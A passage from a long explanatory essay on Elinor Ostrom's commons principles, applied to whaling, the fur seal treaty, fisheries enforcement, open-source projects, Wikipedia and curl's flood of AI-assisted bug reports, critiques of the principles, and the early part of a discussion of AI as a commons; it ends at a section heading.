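Many people at the Commission suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, though probably not on such a scale. The Soviet government opposed international observers for years, and none boarded its fleets until 1972. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how catcher boats with an illegal whale radioed ahead so the factory ship's crew could distract the observer for the half hour or so they needed. Soviet fleets killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year.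 Even so, the large-scale illegal hunting ended, which suggests imperfect outside monitoring was much better than none.

The full story of Soviet whaling came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov revealed it to a conference of 1,500 scientists in 1993. Some of his colleagues had secretly kept the true records. Berzin, a colleague who had worked with the fleets, recounts the deception in his memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*.

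### A ban, and three ways around it

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Any country can join the Commission, and by then many members had no whaling industry. Countries that did not hunt whales outvoted those that did, so the moratorium was not a case of users restraining themselves. It helped to end most industrial whaling, although many companies had already stopped because whales had become too scarce to hunt profitably. Many humpback populations have since grown strongly, but Antarctic blue whales remain far below their original numbers.

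The convention allows a government to avoid such a decision in three ways. It can object, as Norway did, and Norwegian whalers still kill several hundred minke whales a year. It can permit whaling for research, which is exempt from the catch limits. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure but began a large research hunt in the Antarctic in 1987. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the programme's permits were not for scientific research as the convention defines it. A government can also leave the convention, as Japan did on 30 June 2019. Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day but ended its Antarctic hunt.

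### Four governments and the fur seals

Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea but gather each summer to breed on a few islands. In 1911 the United States, Russia and Japan controlled the main breeding islands. Hunters on land could select young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with many females. Hunters at sea, mostly from Canada and Japan, also shot pregnant and nursing females, and many of the seals they shot sank and were lost.

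An earlier attempt to limit fur seal hunting had failed because outsiders could ignore it. An arbitration between Britain and the United States in 1893 led to a closed season and a protected zone around the American islands, but these rules did not bind Japan. Japanese ships moved in, and the American herd, which had once numbered perhaps two million, fell to a few hundred thousand at most.

The treaty of 1911 included all four governments, with Britain acting for Canada. It banned hunting at sea, except by Indigenous people using traditional methods. In return, the United States and Russia each gave 15 per cent of their skins to Canada and 15 per cent to Japan, and Japan gave each of the others 10 per cent of its skins. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance.

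A simplified example shows why all sides could gain. Suppose one country owns all the islands and earns 50 a year, while two others hunt at sea and earn 10 each. If those two stop hunting, the island harvest grows to 100. The owner can give each of them 15 and still keep 70, so all three are better off. If either of the two resumed hunting at sea, it would risk losing its 15 to earn about 10.

The governments could also enforce the ban. Any member's navy could seize a ship hunting seals illegally on the high seas, though the ship's own country held the trial. Members refused to import skins from seals killed at sea. London was the centre of the sealskin trade, so sealers from non-member countries would have struggled to find a buyer. The ozone treaty later used similar trade restrictions.

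The American seal herd had grown to well over a million by about 1940. Much of this growth was due to the treaty, but the United States also stopped commercial killing on its islands for five years from 1912. Japan ended the treaty in 1941, complaining that the seals were eating too many fish. The four governments made a similar agreement in 1957 that lasted until 1984.

| | Regional fisheries bodies | Whaling Commission | Fur seal treaty |
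|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Outsiders may fish, and newcomers want a share | Any country can join; no national shares until 1962 | All four sealing powers, with a closed market for outsiders |
| Monitoring | Mainly by flag states, with some observers and joint inspections | Each country's own inspectors until 1972 | Harvests on a few known islands, and naval patrols at sea |
| Sanctions | Mainly by flag states; some bodies can also restrict fishing or trade | Left to each whaling country | Any member could seize a ship |
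| Exit | Members can object or leave | Members can object, issue research permits or leave | One year's notice after the first 14 years, at the cost of a share of the skins |

Some of the fur seal treaty's advantages would be hard to copy for tuna. Tuna do not gather on an island where one government can count them, and dozens of countries catch them. But the treaty's negotiators created other advantages by paying the countries that had to stop and making outsiders' catches hard to sell. Bluefin tuna recovered under some similar conditions, with national quotas, cross-border inspections and one dominant market.

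### Ports, satellites and new treaties

Port states can enforce fishing rules when a flag state won't, because a boat must eventually land its catch. The Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, requires its members to refuse port services to foreign vessels that have fished illegally. ICCAT strengthened its port rules in 2025. A captain can still look for a more lenient port, so the controls work better as more countries adopt them.

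Satellites have made it much harder to fish undetected. Many vessels must carry transmitters, and radar satellites can detect some that switch them off. But Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that maps fishing by satellite, reported in 2024 that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems, many of them off Africa and South Asia. Tracking doesn't show exactly what is in a vessel's hold, and somebody still has to punish offenders.

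The World Trade Organization's fisheries subsidies agreement took effect in September 2025. It bans government support for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks unless the support helps them recover, and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. Negotiators left rules on most subsidies that create oversized fleets to a second agreement. If governments do not adopt those rules within four years, the first agreement will lapse unless they decide to keep it.

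The High Seas Treaty came into force on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026). By mid-March it had 86, including China, Japan and Norway, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2026). Members can create protected areas by a three-quarters majority if they can't reach consensus, so a single government cannot block one. But Climate Adaptation Platform's *High Seas Treaty Unlocks Global Ocean Conservation Progress* explains that regional fisheries bodies keep their power to set quotas. The treaty requires its first conference to meet within a year of its entry into force (UNSW, 2025), so by January 2027.

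## Do open-source software and shared knowledge follow the same principles?

Any number of people can copy a computer program without using it up, whereas a whale that one fleet kills is lost to every other fleet. Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute its code. The volunteers and companies that write it, like the editors of Wikipedia, have to attract contributions, reject bad ones and avoid exhausting the people who check them, but they do not have to limit use. Some large projects have come to follow many of Ostrom's principles, while most small ones manage with one leader and few written rules. AI has recently made contributions much easier to produce, which has overloaded many of the people who check them.

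### What can run out when copying is free

Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, classed useful knowledge as a public good because it is hard to stop people from using it and using it does not deplete it. They still called it a commons, by which they meant more broadly a shared resource that is vulnerable to social dilemmas. Open access can ruin a pasture, but in publishing, where it means that anyone may read a work for free, it usually does good.

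The dangers they listed were enclosure, pollution and failure to last. Enclosure means fencing off knowledge that used to be free, for example with patents. If too many firms hold patents on the steps of a piece of medical research, nobody may be able to carry it out, so the knowledge is underused rather than overused. Knowledge can also disappear more easily when it is stored digitally than when it is on paper. When hundreds of libraries each owned a printed journal, no single decision could remove it, but a publisher can withdraw a digital journal from all of them at once.

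Another danger is that people will use a program without helping to write it. Mancur Olson expected large groups to suffer most from this, but his argument applies differently to software. When more farmers share a canal, each gets less water and has less reason to repair it. A program stays just as useful to each user when others start using it. Suppose that fixing a fault would take a programmer 50 hours and save most users only one hour each. They will leave it alone, but a company that would save 80 hours will fix it, and everyone else will get the repair free. The more users a program has, the more likely it is that one of them will gain enough from a repair to make it.

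The scarcest resource is often the attention of the maintainers, who decide which changes go into a program and keep it working. Anyone can send them a report, and an hour spent on one report is not available for another. Their attention therefore has both properties of a common-pool resource, in that it is hard to keep people from using it and each use leaves less for others. The code has only the first property, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else.

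### What the knowledge commons framework changes

Hess and Ostrom warned that the eight principles came from "small, homogeneous systems" and left open whether they applied to knowledge. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepted the analogy with older commons but thought the differences were fundamental. Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017), in *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, responded to such differences by adapting Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework. They kept its basic method, in which researchers describe the resource, the community and the rules, then study how people interact and what results, but they changed what researchers should look for at each step.

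| | Pasture or fishery | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Nature supplies it | People must create it, usually from earlier knowledge |
| Boundaries | Partly natural | People build them, with patents, licences or secrecy |
| Community | Often people who live nearby | Often people who come together to make something |
| Use by outsiders | Leaves less for members | Often adds to the total benefit |
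| What is scarce | The resource itself | Time, money and credit for the work |

A community of this kind shapes its resource and its own membership at the same time, so the framework separates the two less sharply than Ostrom's does. It also gives weight to the stories members tell about how their project began. Researchers have used it to study open-source software, news agencies and how roller derby players allocate their stage names. It guides case studies but does not test the eight principles.

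### How Wikipedia governs itself

English Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit most articles, and changes normally appear at once. Articles that attract vandals are often open only to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. For the most disputed subjects, the usual threshold is 30 days and 500 edits.

Other editors check changes afterwards. They can put articles on a watchlist, compare any two versions and restore an old one in seconds. Software projects usually check changes before accepting them, because a faulty one may soon be running on millions of machines. Programmers working on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, send their changes to the maintainer of the relevant part, who passes the accepted ones up towards the project's founder, Linus Torvalds.

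Wikipedia editors who disagree first discuss the dispute on the article's discussion page. They can then ask an uninvolved editor for an opinion or invite the whole community to comment. Editors choose volunteer administrators to deal with misconduct. An elected Arbitration Committee hears disputes the community could not settle, but it rules only on people's behavior, not on what an article should say.

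Wikipedia's penalties rise in steps. The first standard warning to a vandal is worded as if the edit were an innocent mistake, and the fourth is final. An administrator can then block the account, often for about a day at first, then for longer and eventually indefinitely. Someone who causes trouble on one subject may lose only the right to edit that subject, and blocked editors can appeal. With a few exceptions, nobody may undo other people's work on the same page more than three times in 24 hours, a limit that makes a common offence easy to see.

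Wikipedia's servers belong to the Wikimedia Foundation, a charity, rather than to the editors. In 2019 the Foundation banned an English Wikipedia administrator for a year without using the editors' own procedures, and several administrators resigned in protest. The Foundation then let the Arbitration Committee review the case. The committee lifted the ban but did not restore his administrator powers. The protesters were defending what Ostrom called a recognised right to organise.

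Of Ostrom's principles, clear membership fits Wikipedia worst, because a blocked vandal can often return with a new account. This is manageable as long as undoing a bad edit takes less work than making one.

### Leaving with a copy

Anyone who dislikes the way a project's leaders behave can copy all its code or text and start a rival version, which programmers call forking. An unhappy fisher can leave a fishing ground but can't duplicate its fish stock elsewhere.

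Forking limits what leaders can do, but only if enough contributors would leave. Suppose a leader's decision leaves each of 20 contributors worse off by 5 units a year, and running a fork, a separate version of the project, would take work worth 60 units a year. If five contributors left, each would have to do work worth 12 units, so they would do better to stay, but if fifteen left, each would do work worth only 4 units and would gain by leaving. The threat of a fork therefore protects a majority much better than a small minority.

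In 2002, many of Spanish Wikipedia's editors left to start their own encyclopedia, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertisements, which it never has. In March 2024, the company behind the database program Redis replaced its open-source licence with more restrictive ones, and within days developers from several companies launched a fork called Valkey. In May 2025, Redis began offering an open-source licence again.

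A copy soon falls behind if nobody maintains it. The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has an estimated thirty billion installations. In November 2026 its leader, Daniel Stenberg, described a project in which AI agents had rewritten curl in another programming language for a reported $8,600. During the roughly three weeks this took, curl's developers made about 200 bug fixes that the new version lacked. Stenberg argued that curl's community and pace of development are harder to reproduce than its code.

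Forking would also weaken any agreement to hold something back, because anyone who objected could take the code and carry on without the restraint.

### Most projects end early

Schweik and English (2013), in *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*, summarised their five-year study, published as a book in 2012, which covered failed projects as well as famous ones. They used records of 107,747 projects in 2006 and 174,333 in 2009 from SourceForge, then one of the largest open-source software hosting sites. They also invited the administrators of 50,000 projects to take a survey and received 1,403 usable replies.

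A project passed the first stage if it released any software. It passed the second if it made at least three meaningful releases and was useful to at least a few people, so a project with two programmers and a small audience could count as a success.

| Outcome by 2009 | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before a first release | 67,126 | 39% |
| Abandoned after a first release | 53,450 | 31% |
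| Successful after a first release | 24,899 | 14% |
| Still active but too early to judge | 28,858 | 17% |

Before the first release, projects did best if their leader devoted a lot of time to them and set clear goals. After it, the strongest predictors of success were downloads, bug reports, leadership, and help from people outside the official team. A model built on such factors correctly classified 448 of 500 projects as successes or failures. Downloads are weaker evidence than they seem, because the definition of success already required some users. Successful projects also tended to gain a developer, have some financial backing, and offer small tasks that newcomers could take on.

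Several factors that matter in villages made no measurable difference to whether software projects succeeded. Trust among developers was generally high and did not differ much between successful and abandoned projects, nor did the variety of members' backgrounds. Of 190 successful projects with more than one developer, 99 included people on different continents, and many successful teams had rarely or never met in person.

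Giving members a say in the rules, Ostrom's third principle, did not distinguish successful projects from failed ones either. Most projects of both kinds had what programmers call a benevolent dictator, a leader who makes the major decisions. Contributors may accept this because the right to fork lets them leave with everything they have built. Another reason is that most teams had only one to three people. Many of the programmers whom Schweik and English interviewed did not think they had any rules, although the software that stored their code controlled who could change it.

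Successful projects became somewhat more formal as they grew. But the sample contained few large teams, so it is weak evidence about whether big projects need Ostrom's principles. The survey's response rate was also under 3 per cent.

A newer study, *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), compared the first and latest versions of the governance files of 637 projects on the hosting site GitHub. These files set out who may decide what. In projects that had revised them on a later day, the average number of kinds of role rose from 3.5 to 4.0, and kinds of action from 3.9 to 4.5. Less than half of each increase remained when the team compared equal amounts of text. The mixture of "may", "should" and "must" hardly changed, so projects were spreading responsibility without becoming stricter.

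Some well-known projects have gone further. Debian, another operating system, moved to annual elections through a process that began in 1997, and Python's developers now elect a board, while Linux is still led by its founder. Noori and colleagues measured what the rules said, not whether people obeyed them or whether the projects did better as a result. *GitHub OSS Governance File Dataset* (2023) argues that testing Ostrom's principles on open-source projects in general still requires a large comparison of governance files.

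### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Eric Raymond, an advocate of open source, wrote that with enough people looking, "all bugs are shallow". Schweik and English thought their data supported him. AI has since enabled many more people to find faults, but it has not increased the number who can judge and repair them.

For years curl paid rewards for reports of genuine security flaws. During 2025, people sent it many worthless reports written with AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but reporters stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day, and penalties that rise with each offence cannot work for the same reason. Public shaming helped only a little. In February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards.

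The junk then disappeared, but the pressure grew. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate. Of these, 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the flood of AI reports. Almost all the reporters used AI. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. He expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November it had confirmed 81.

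Many of these reports make the software safer. In September a researcher at Anthropic used an AI scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, and the developers brought their next release forward by two weeks to fix it. But better reports can mean more work, because maintainers have to deal with a real flaw but can throw away junk. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg said that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

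The curl project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and several other projects also took a break. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers, but no new company signed up. He concluded that commercial users were not worried, though they may also have been leaving others to pay. He had feared a backlog in August, but it did not arrive, and the first week brought seven reports and one confirmed flaw.

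The relief did not last, and by October, Stenberg wrote, all the key maintainers felt "brought to the brink". On 26 October, curl began handling minor flaws in public so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Serious flaws stay private until the developers have a fix. Stenberg saw no way to avoid giving attackers slightly more time to exploit the publicly handled flaws, so he limited the change to minor ones, which do less harm. The project cannot ignore minor flaws, because if it refuses to list a genuine one in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and another body will list it.

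Wikipedia's editors have also tried to reduce the work of checking. Deleting an article can take a week of discussion, but in August 2025 they agreed that administrators could immediately delete articles that AI had plainly written and no human had reviewed. Signs of this include references to books that do not exist.

### Scrapers and new fences

AI companies also use automated programs called scrapers to copy websites for training data. Copying leaves the text intact but uses limited server capacity. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used for downloading its images and video had grown by half since January 2024, largely because of scrapers. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, because they request many rarely read pages that are not stored on servers near the user.

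*Re:Commons* (McDonald, Currie and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble at museums, libraries and archives, based on interviews and workshops with 115 people in the field. Traffic at some institutions was as heavy as in an attack meant to knock a website offline. The participants were willing to share their collections with AI companies, but they had no dialogue with the scrapers' operators and resorted to blocking bots. McDonald and colleagues regard these blocks as a new form of enclosure, because blocking undermines the openness the institutions want to protect.

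Their proposal is to keep the content free but make industrial-scale users help pay for the infrastructure. The Wikimedia Foundation already sells companies a high-volume service. The Sharing Shift, a project of the Open Knowledge Foundation and the French research organisation CNRS, is developing new licences and governance models to combine with lawsuits. This work is meant to give contributors "enforceable boundaries", which resemble Ostrom's first principle but have to work across many countries. A company that runs a scraper has little reason to pay unless the institution can identify it and a court can make it comply.

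## What do critics say the design principles leave out?

Critics of Ostrom's eight design principles say she paid too little attention to who gets excluded. Every boundary around a commons keeps some users out, as museums do when they block scrapers to protect their websites. Critics also object that aid agencies turned her list into a recipe, and that people usually piece their institutions together instead of designing them. Ostrom answered the objection about recipes well and the one about design partially, but her principles offer little protection against unfairness.

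### When a list becomes a recipe

Since the 1980s, many governments have handed some control of forests, fisheries and wildlife to local users, often with money from aid agencies. Agrawal (2002), in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, cites a survey in which more than 50 governments claimed to be doing so for forests. Ostrom's list gives officials a short, clear guide to setting up local committees. The development scholar Frances Cleaver, an early critic, objected in *Reinventing institutions* (2003) to the oversimplified way agencies had turned the principles into policy.

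Under a 1996 law, Namibian communities can register wildlife conservancies, which let them manage wild animals and earn money from them. The requirements are close to a checklist: a representative committee, a constitution, a defined membership, boundaries that neighbours accept and a fair way to share the income. Nunan (2016), in *Governance of Natural Resources*, a guide for British aid officials, notes that these conditions closely follow Ostrom's principles.

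In 1996 the village of Kisakasaka in Zanzibar, with about 750 people, became a pilot for community management of 400 hectares of mangrove forest. It formed a conservation committee, which at first controlled cutting well. Then donors stopped supporting the forestry sector, the government moved the district officer who had started the pilot, and the NGO that gave technical help ran out of money. The committee's executive had appointed most of the other members, and nobody had arranged new elections. Villagers distrusted the members' political ties and their handling of money. A village meeting dissolved the committee in 2001 and replaced it, but the ministry soon abandoned the project. Over the next four years people cut the forest heavily, with little or no enforcement.

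In *The Politics of People* (2011), Saunders examined two such projects in Zanzibar and attributed their poor performance partly to commons theory, which he thought paid too little attention to local politics and social relations. In *The promise of common pool resource theory and the reality of commons projects* (2014), he argued that the theory's model of a rational resource user gives projects little guidance about local values.

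A defender of the principles could reply that Kisakasaka never really met them, because its committee barely answered to the villagers and its only working link to the government was one official. But if a project can so easily acquire a committee and a legal mandate without the members' control that makes them useful, a list of such features is a poor guide to building a commons.

The Namibian conservancies did much better. There were 79 by March 2013, and Nunan reports that they are widely credited with raising local income and increasing wildlife. Local people had wanted these rights before the law existed, so a checklist can evidently work where people already want what it offers. The conservancies also receive their income directly instead of through the state.

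Ostrom never meant the principles as a blueprint, and she argued against the search for universal remedies. In *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas*, Ostrom (2007) wrote, "We should stop striving for simple answers to solve complex problems." She compared policies to medicines, which can have unexpected effects when combined, and wanted people to diagnose a problem before prescribing a remedy.

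Her example was the Maine lobster fishery. In the 1870s the state made it illegal to harvest egg-bearing females, but many fishers scrubbed off the eggs and sold the lobsters anyway. Much later, fishers began to cut a V-shaped notch in the tails of egg-bearing females they caught and throw them back. Others who caught a notched lobster did not sell it either. The notch lasts for two or three moults, so it protects the lobster after her eggs are gone and lets fishers see whether others are cooperating. The practice would fail if lobsters died when handled, if most of them migrated to distant harbours or if the notch disappeared quickly. None of the eight principles mentions marking animals, so an official relying only on the list would not think to ask about it.

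Ostrom (2005) suggested turning the principles into questions, such as how users could define the boundaries of their resource more clearly. Users can answer such questions in their own way, whereas a community must meet a condition of registration whether or not it suits the place. This convincingly answers the charge that Ostrom prescribed a recipe, but it is less useful to an aid official with a limited budget, who may have to set up the committee before anyone has had time to find the answers.

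### Who is outside, and who runs the committee

Some detailed evidence on exclusion comes from Usangu, a river basin in south-western Tanzania that is home to about 500,000 people. *How institutions elude design* (Cleaver and Franks, 2005) draws on a British-funded project there. Franks led the project, and Cleaver studied local livelihoods for it. Farmers irrigate the upper part of the basin's plain, while herders move their cattle between pastures with the seasons.

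Fixed boundaries suit the farmers better than the herders. Herders pay tax and have a vote in their home villages, but for part of the year they need grass and water elsewhere. Officials near the distant pastures asked them to register there too, but the herders were reluctant because they feared paying tax twice. In one village, after farmers complained that cattle were eating their crops, the council set aside a grazing area far away. The herders belonged to the village assembly in name, but the council ignored their view that the land was unsuitable for cattle.

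Membership did not guarantee influence for other groups either. Women, children and young people did much of the work in the irrigated rice fields, but hardly any women sat on the irrigation committees. Women who attended public meetings often said they went just to listen. Some of the poorest people could not follow the discussion because they had never been to school and did not speak Swahili.

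Matching benefits to contributions, as Ostrom's second principle recommends, can push out the poorest, even though many irrigators consider it fair. Poor households in Usangu often farm at the tail end of a canal, where water may not arrive when they have the labour to use it, so they rent out their land and lose their say in how the water is shared. A household that cannot spare anyone to clean the canal weakens its claim further, and the village may give neglected land to someone else.

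Researchers call it "elite capture" when powerful people, such as richer households, men or members of higher castes, take over a local body and its benefits. Nunan gives examples from wildlife programmes in southern Africa. Community leaders in Botswana took vehicles for themselves, traditional leaders in Zimbabwe claimed regular payments and game meat, and some committee members in Namibia voted themselves large loans.

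Capture doesn't always damage the resource. Suppose a forest can supply 1,000 loads of firewood a year to a village of 100 households. An equal division would give each household 10 loads. If the 20 richest households control the committee and take 600 loads, they get 30 each and the other 80 get 5 each. The forest is equally healthy either way, so a researcher who looked only at the trees, or at how long the rules had lasted, would call both cases a success.

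Captured committees can change. In a village in Andhra Pradesh, marginalised groups organised, won seats on the forest committee and reached an agreement over its leading posts, with help from an organisation that had worked there for years. Persha and Andersson studied 174 community groups in India, Kenya, Nepal and Uganda and found that an outside agency's involvement reduced the risk of capture, though they added that there was still very little guidance on how to avoid it. Their finding complicates Ostrom's seventh principle, because the outsiders who might override a community's rules may also be able to protect its weaker members.

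Ostrom's 2007 framework lists fairness and accountability as outcomes to measure separately from the condition of the resource. A researcher using it could record the captured forest as an ecological success and a social failure. This answers the complaint that her school treated survival as the only kind of success, but it does not make the principles fairer. The third principle lets most users help change the rules, though a majority can still ignore a minority, and no principle gives outsiders a say.

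The omission matters more for companies and states than for most villages, because Ostrom deliberately left out cases in which users could do major harm to others. A price-fixing cartel with clear membership, careful monitoring and penalties that rise with each offence would satisfy many of her principles while cheating its customers.

### Rules pieced together from custom

Cleaver's other objection is to the word "design". She uses "institutional bricolage" for the way people piece rules together from custom, kinship, law and habit, often without fully intending to. Cleaver and de Koning (2015), in *Furthering critical institutionalism*, give the examples of a women's savings group that also collects the charge for water and a forest association that supports members when they fall ill. People trust a borrowed arrangement because it looks familiar, but the arrangements they can make are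 limited by what they have to borrow from.

In Usangu, Cleaver and Franks found that people strongly preferred reconciliation to formal punishment. They usually took a dispute to village elders first, and turned to formal bodies only if that failed. Neighbours overlooked some free riding and often left punishment to the gods or the ancestors. When they did impose a fine, the amount depended on what the offender could afford, and they might accept a cooking pot, a stool or a small animal instead of cash. The proceeds often paid for a feast or a beer party to "celebrate forgiveness". Reconciliation could take far longer than a quick ruling, but people accepted the delay because they might need the offender's labour, trade or help in a bad year.

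People in Usangu also fitted monitoring into their daily routine. At a new handpump in the village of Ukwaheri, the committee unlocked the pump only at certain hours. Its members were there then to fetch their own water, so they could see how much each household took and charge it accordingly.

Ostrom's own cases contain a good deal of this. Japanese patrols kept quiet about theft during a depression, fines in medieval Castellón probably varied with what people could pay, and Törbel's villagers counted their cows partly to share out cheese. In Cleaver and Franks's summary, the principles require villagers to apply sanctions "consistently, rapidly and impersonally", but Ostrom wrote in 1990 that penalties should depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Their criticism therefore does more damage to the version used in project documents than to her original list.

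Some disagreement remains over two of the principles. Ostrom's sixth is that conflict resolution should be quick and low-cost, but people in Usangu were willing to give up speed and low cost to keep the peace. Her eighth is that governing bodies should be nested. When the project tried to unite farmers, herders and domestic water users in a single body for one part of the basin, local people saw it as one more institution demanding their time and money. The effort made some progress later, with continued support from the government's basin water office. Farmers along one canal fit easily into a larger irrigation body, but herders and a downstream hydroelectric company have little in common with them except the river.

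The evidence from Usangu shows what people preferred, but not that their preferences protected the water. The Great Ruaha River below the basin began to dry up in the dry season in the mid-1990s, and the dry periods grew longer. Population growth and irrigation may have caused this regardless of how villagers treated offenders, and Cleaver and Franks did not compare places that used reconciliation with those that used formal fines. They also found that already marginalised people got less leeway over rules and fines. Cleaver saw something similar at a village water pump in Zimbabwe, where women related to the dominant family could negotiate over the rules, while a poor woman quickly paid charges she could not afford.

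Bricolage is a central idea in critical institutionalism, a school that studies how history, power and everyday relationships shape the rules people live by. Its members doubt that people decide whether to follow rules mainly by calculating costs and benefits, but they do not always reach the same conclusions. One researcher in Usangu found less conflict than she had expected and thought overlapping authorities helped people settle disputes creatively. Another, after many years of studying customary and state arrangements in the same region, concluded that the two together put herders, poor women and fishers at a double disadvantage.

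The school has also found that an institution can last without doing its official job. A water users' association in the Peruvian Andes did not carry out its water management tasks, but it survived and remained influential because it served other purposes that local people valued. Much early research on the commons treated an institution's long life as proof of good management, and this finding seriously challenges that assumption.

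Cleaver and de Koning admit that policy-makers find such complex accounts hard to use. One researcher gave up trying to map all the institutions in a river basin and instead followed the water, studying the ones he met on the way. In *The critical institutional analysis and development (CIAD) framework*, Whaley (2018) proposed a way to study power and meaning while keeping the research usable for policy. Critical institutionalists cannot yet predict which borrowed arrangements will protect a resource, so their work is more useful for explaining why a project failed than for deciding what officials should do instead.

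### More than thirty conditions

Arun Agrawal doubted that researchers could settle such questions by making lists of conditions. In *Common Property Institutions and Sustainable Governance of Resources* (2001), he compared three major books on the commons, including Ostrom's, with the wider literature and counted more than thirty proposed conditions for success. He called making such lists a "flawed and impossibly costly research task".

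The number of possible combinations supports his argument. Eleven features already had more combinations than the available cases could cover, and thirty conditions have more than a billion. Even a researcher who considered only two conditions at a time would have 435 pairs to examine. Usable cases are also scarce. Ostrom reports that one team reviewing forest management could analyse only 31 of 110 case studies because the rest lacked necessary information.

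Researchers who leave out conditions to make their task manageable may credit the wrong one for a commons' success. Agrawal thought commons researchers had concentrated on local rules and neglected the resource and the world outside the village. Of the fourteen conditions Robert Wade proposed after studying villages in southern India, only one concerned relationships with outsiders.

Ostrom accepted the long list of variables and added to it, but denied that every study had to measure them all. Her SES framework, a longer list of variables that describe a resource and its users, arranges them in levels so that researchers can examine the details only where they matter. For example, a study of irrigation canals can leave out details that matter only in a lobster fishery, such as how long a notch lasts in a lobster's tail. This greatly reduces the work, but researchers still have to know which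 variables are safe to ignore. Agrawal thought this so difficult because the effect of one variable often depends on the others, as Ostrom herself wrote.

The same doubt applies to the large case comparisons, because they tested only eleven features. Many of the neglected conditions, such as outside markets and governments, are also the ones that differ most between a mountain village and a group of global companies.

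## What exactly would be the commons in an AI race?

Ostrom's principles concern a resource and the people who use it, so applying them to AI requires identifying the resource. Some writers say it is the data, chips and models used to build AI. Others say it is safety, which a race uses up. Ostrom's two frameworks for describing a commons make these answers easier to compare, and both are easier to understand when applied to a fishery first.

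### Two descriptions of a lobster fishery

The IAD framework is a checklist for describing who may do what, and under which rules. Its central part is the action situation, in which people or organisations make choices that together produce an outcome. Cole, Epstein and McGinnis (2019) explain in *Combining the IAD and SES Frameworks* that Ostrom meant the action situation as a more general form of the games that economists study. Seven kinds of rule shape the situation, and participants hold positions in it and choose actions based on what they know, how much control they have over the result, and what they would gain or lose from each result.

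| Kind of rule | What it settles | In Maine's lobster fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | Licensed fisher, zone councillor, state warden |
| Boundary | Who may take up a role | A fisher needs a licence, and a harbour that accepts him or her |
| Choice | What each role may or must do | Fishers may set a limited number of traps and must throw back egg-bearing females |
| Aggregation | How separate choices combine | Licence holders vote for their zone council |
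| Information | Who knows what | A notch in the tail marks a protected female |
| Payoff | Who gains and who pays | Fishers keep their catch, but intruders may lose their traps |
| Scope | Which results the rules cover | The number of traps and which lobsters to spare, but not the total catch |

The framework also separates three levels of choice. Setting a trap is an operational choice. Deciding on a trap limit is a collective choice, because it changes the rules for setting traps. Maine's legislature made a constitutional choice in 1995, when it decided that licence holders would elect the councils.

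The SES framework describes the resource more fully. In Maine's lobster fishery, the resource system is the coastal water and the resource units are the lobsters. The governance system consists of state law, zone councils and harbour territories, and the actors are the fishers. More detailed variables for the resource units include how far they move and whether they carry distinctive markings, such as the notch in a lobster's tail.

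Cole and colleagues find opposite faults in the IAD and SES frameworks and recommend using them together. The IAD framework gives little detail about particular variables and neglects unequal power, while most studies that use the SES framework list many factors without explaining how those factors produced the result.

### Sharing the ingredients of AI

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the ingredients of AI as resources that communities could hold in common. Garrido-Merchán sorts them into five layers: data, computing power, models, the knowledge and tests that developers use to judge models, and energy. He crosses these layers with Ostrom's eight principles to make a grid of 40 cells, in which he places ten types of institution, such as data cooperatives and public supercomputers. One of his examples is BLOOM, a language model that an open collaboration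 trained on a public supercomputer and released for others to use.

Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, so he has to explain how such resources can run out. Like Hess and Ostrom, he points to the labour of maintaining them, since somebody has to clean a dataset, record where it came from and defend its licence. A test also loses its value once developers have trained models on its answers. Computing power and electricity run out in the ordinary sense.

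Ostrom's definition of a common-pool resource also requires that it be difficult to keep people out, and computing power does not meet this requirement. Garrido-Merchán himself describes it as excludable, since the owner of a data centre can refuse access. His own definition depends on who makes the decisions, so it covers resources that a group chooses to share as well as those it cannot avoid sharing.

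He rates how well institutions have developed in each cell on a four-point scale, and calls the result "a map, not a measurement". Graduated sanctions and energy are the weakest areas. For example, hospitals that train a model together have few penalties short of expulsion for a member that sends in corrupted work.

His main claim is that institutions last longer when they pool several layers, because a group that shares only a model still depends on whoever owns the chips. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Many of his examples are only a few years old, and he acknowledges that the public programmes that aim to cover all five layers have only partly succeeded.

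Garrido-Merchán is mainly concerned about the concentration of AI in a few hands, and his proposals would do little to slow a race. A public supercomputer would let more people train models, which may be fairer but could also add competitors.

### Using up a margin of safety

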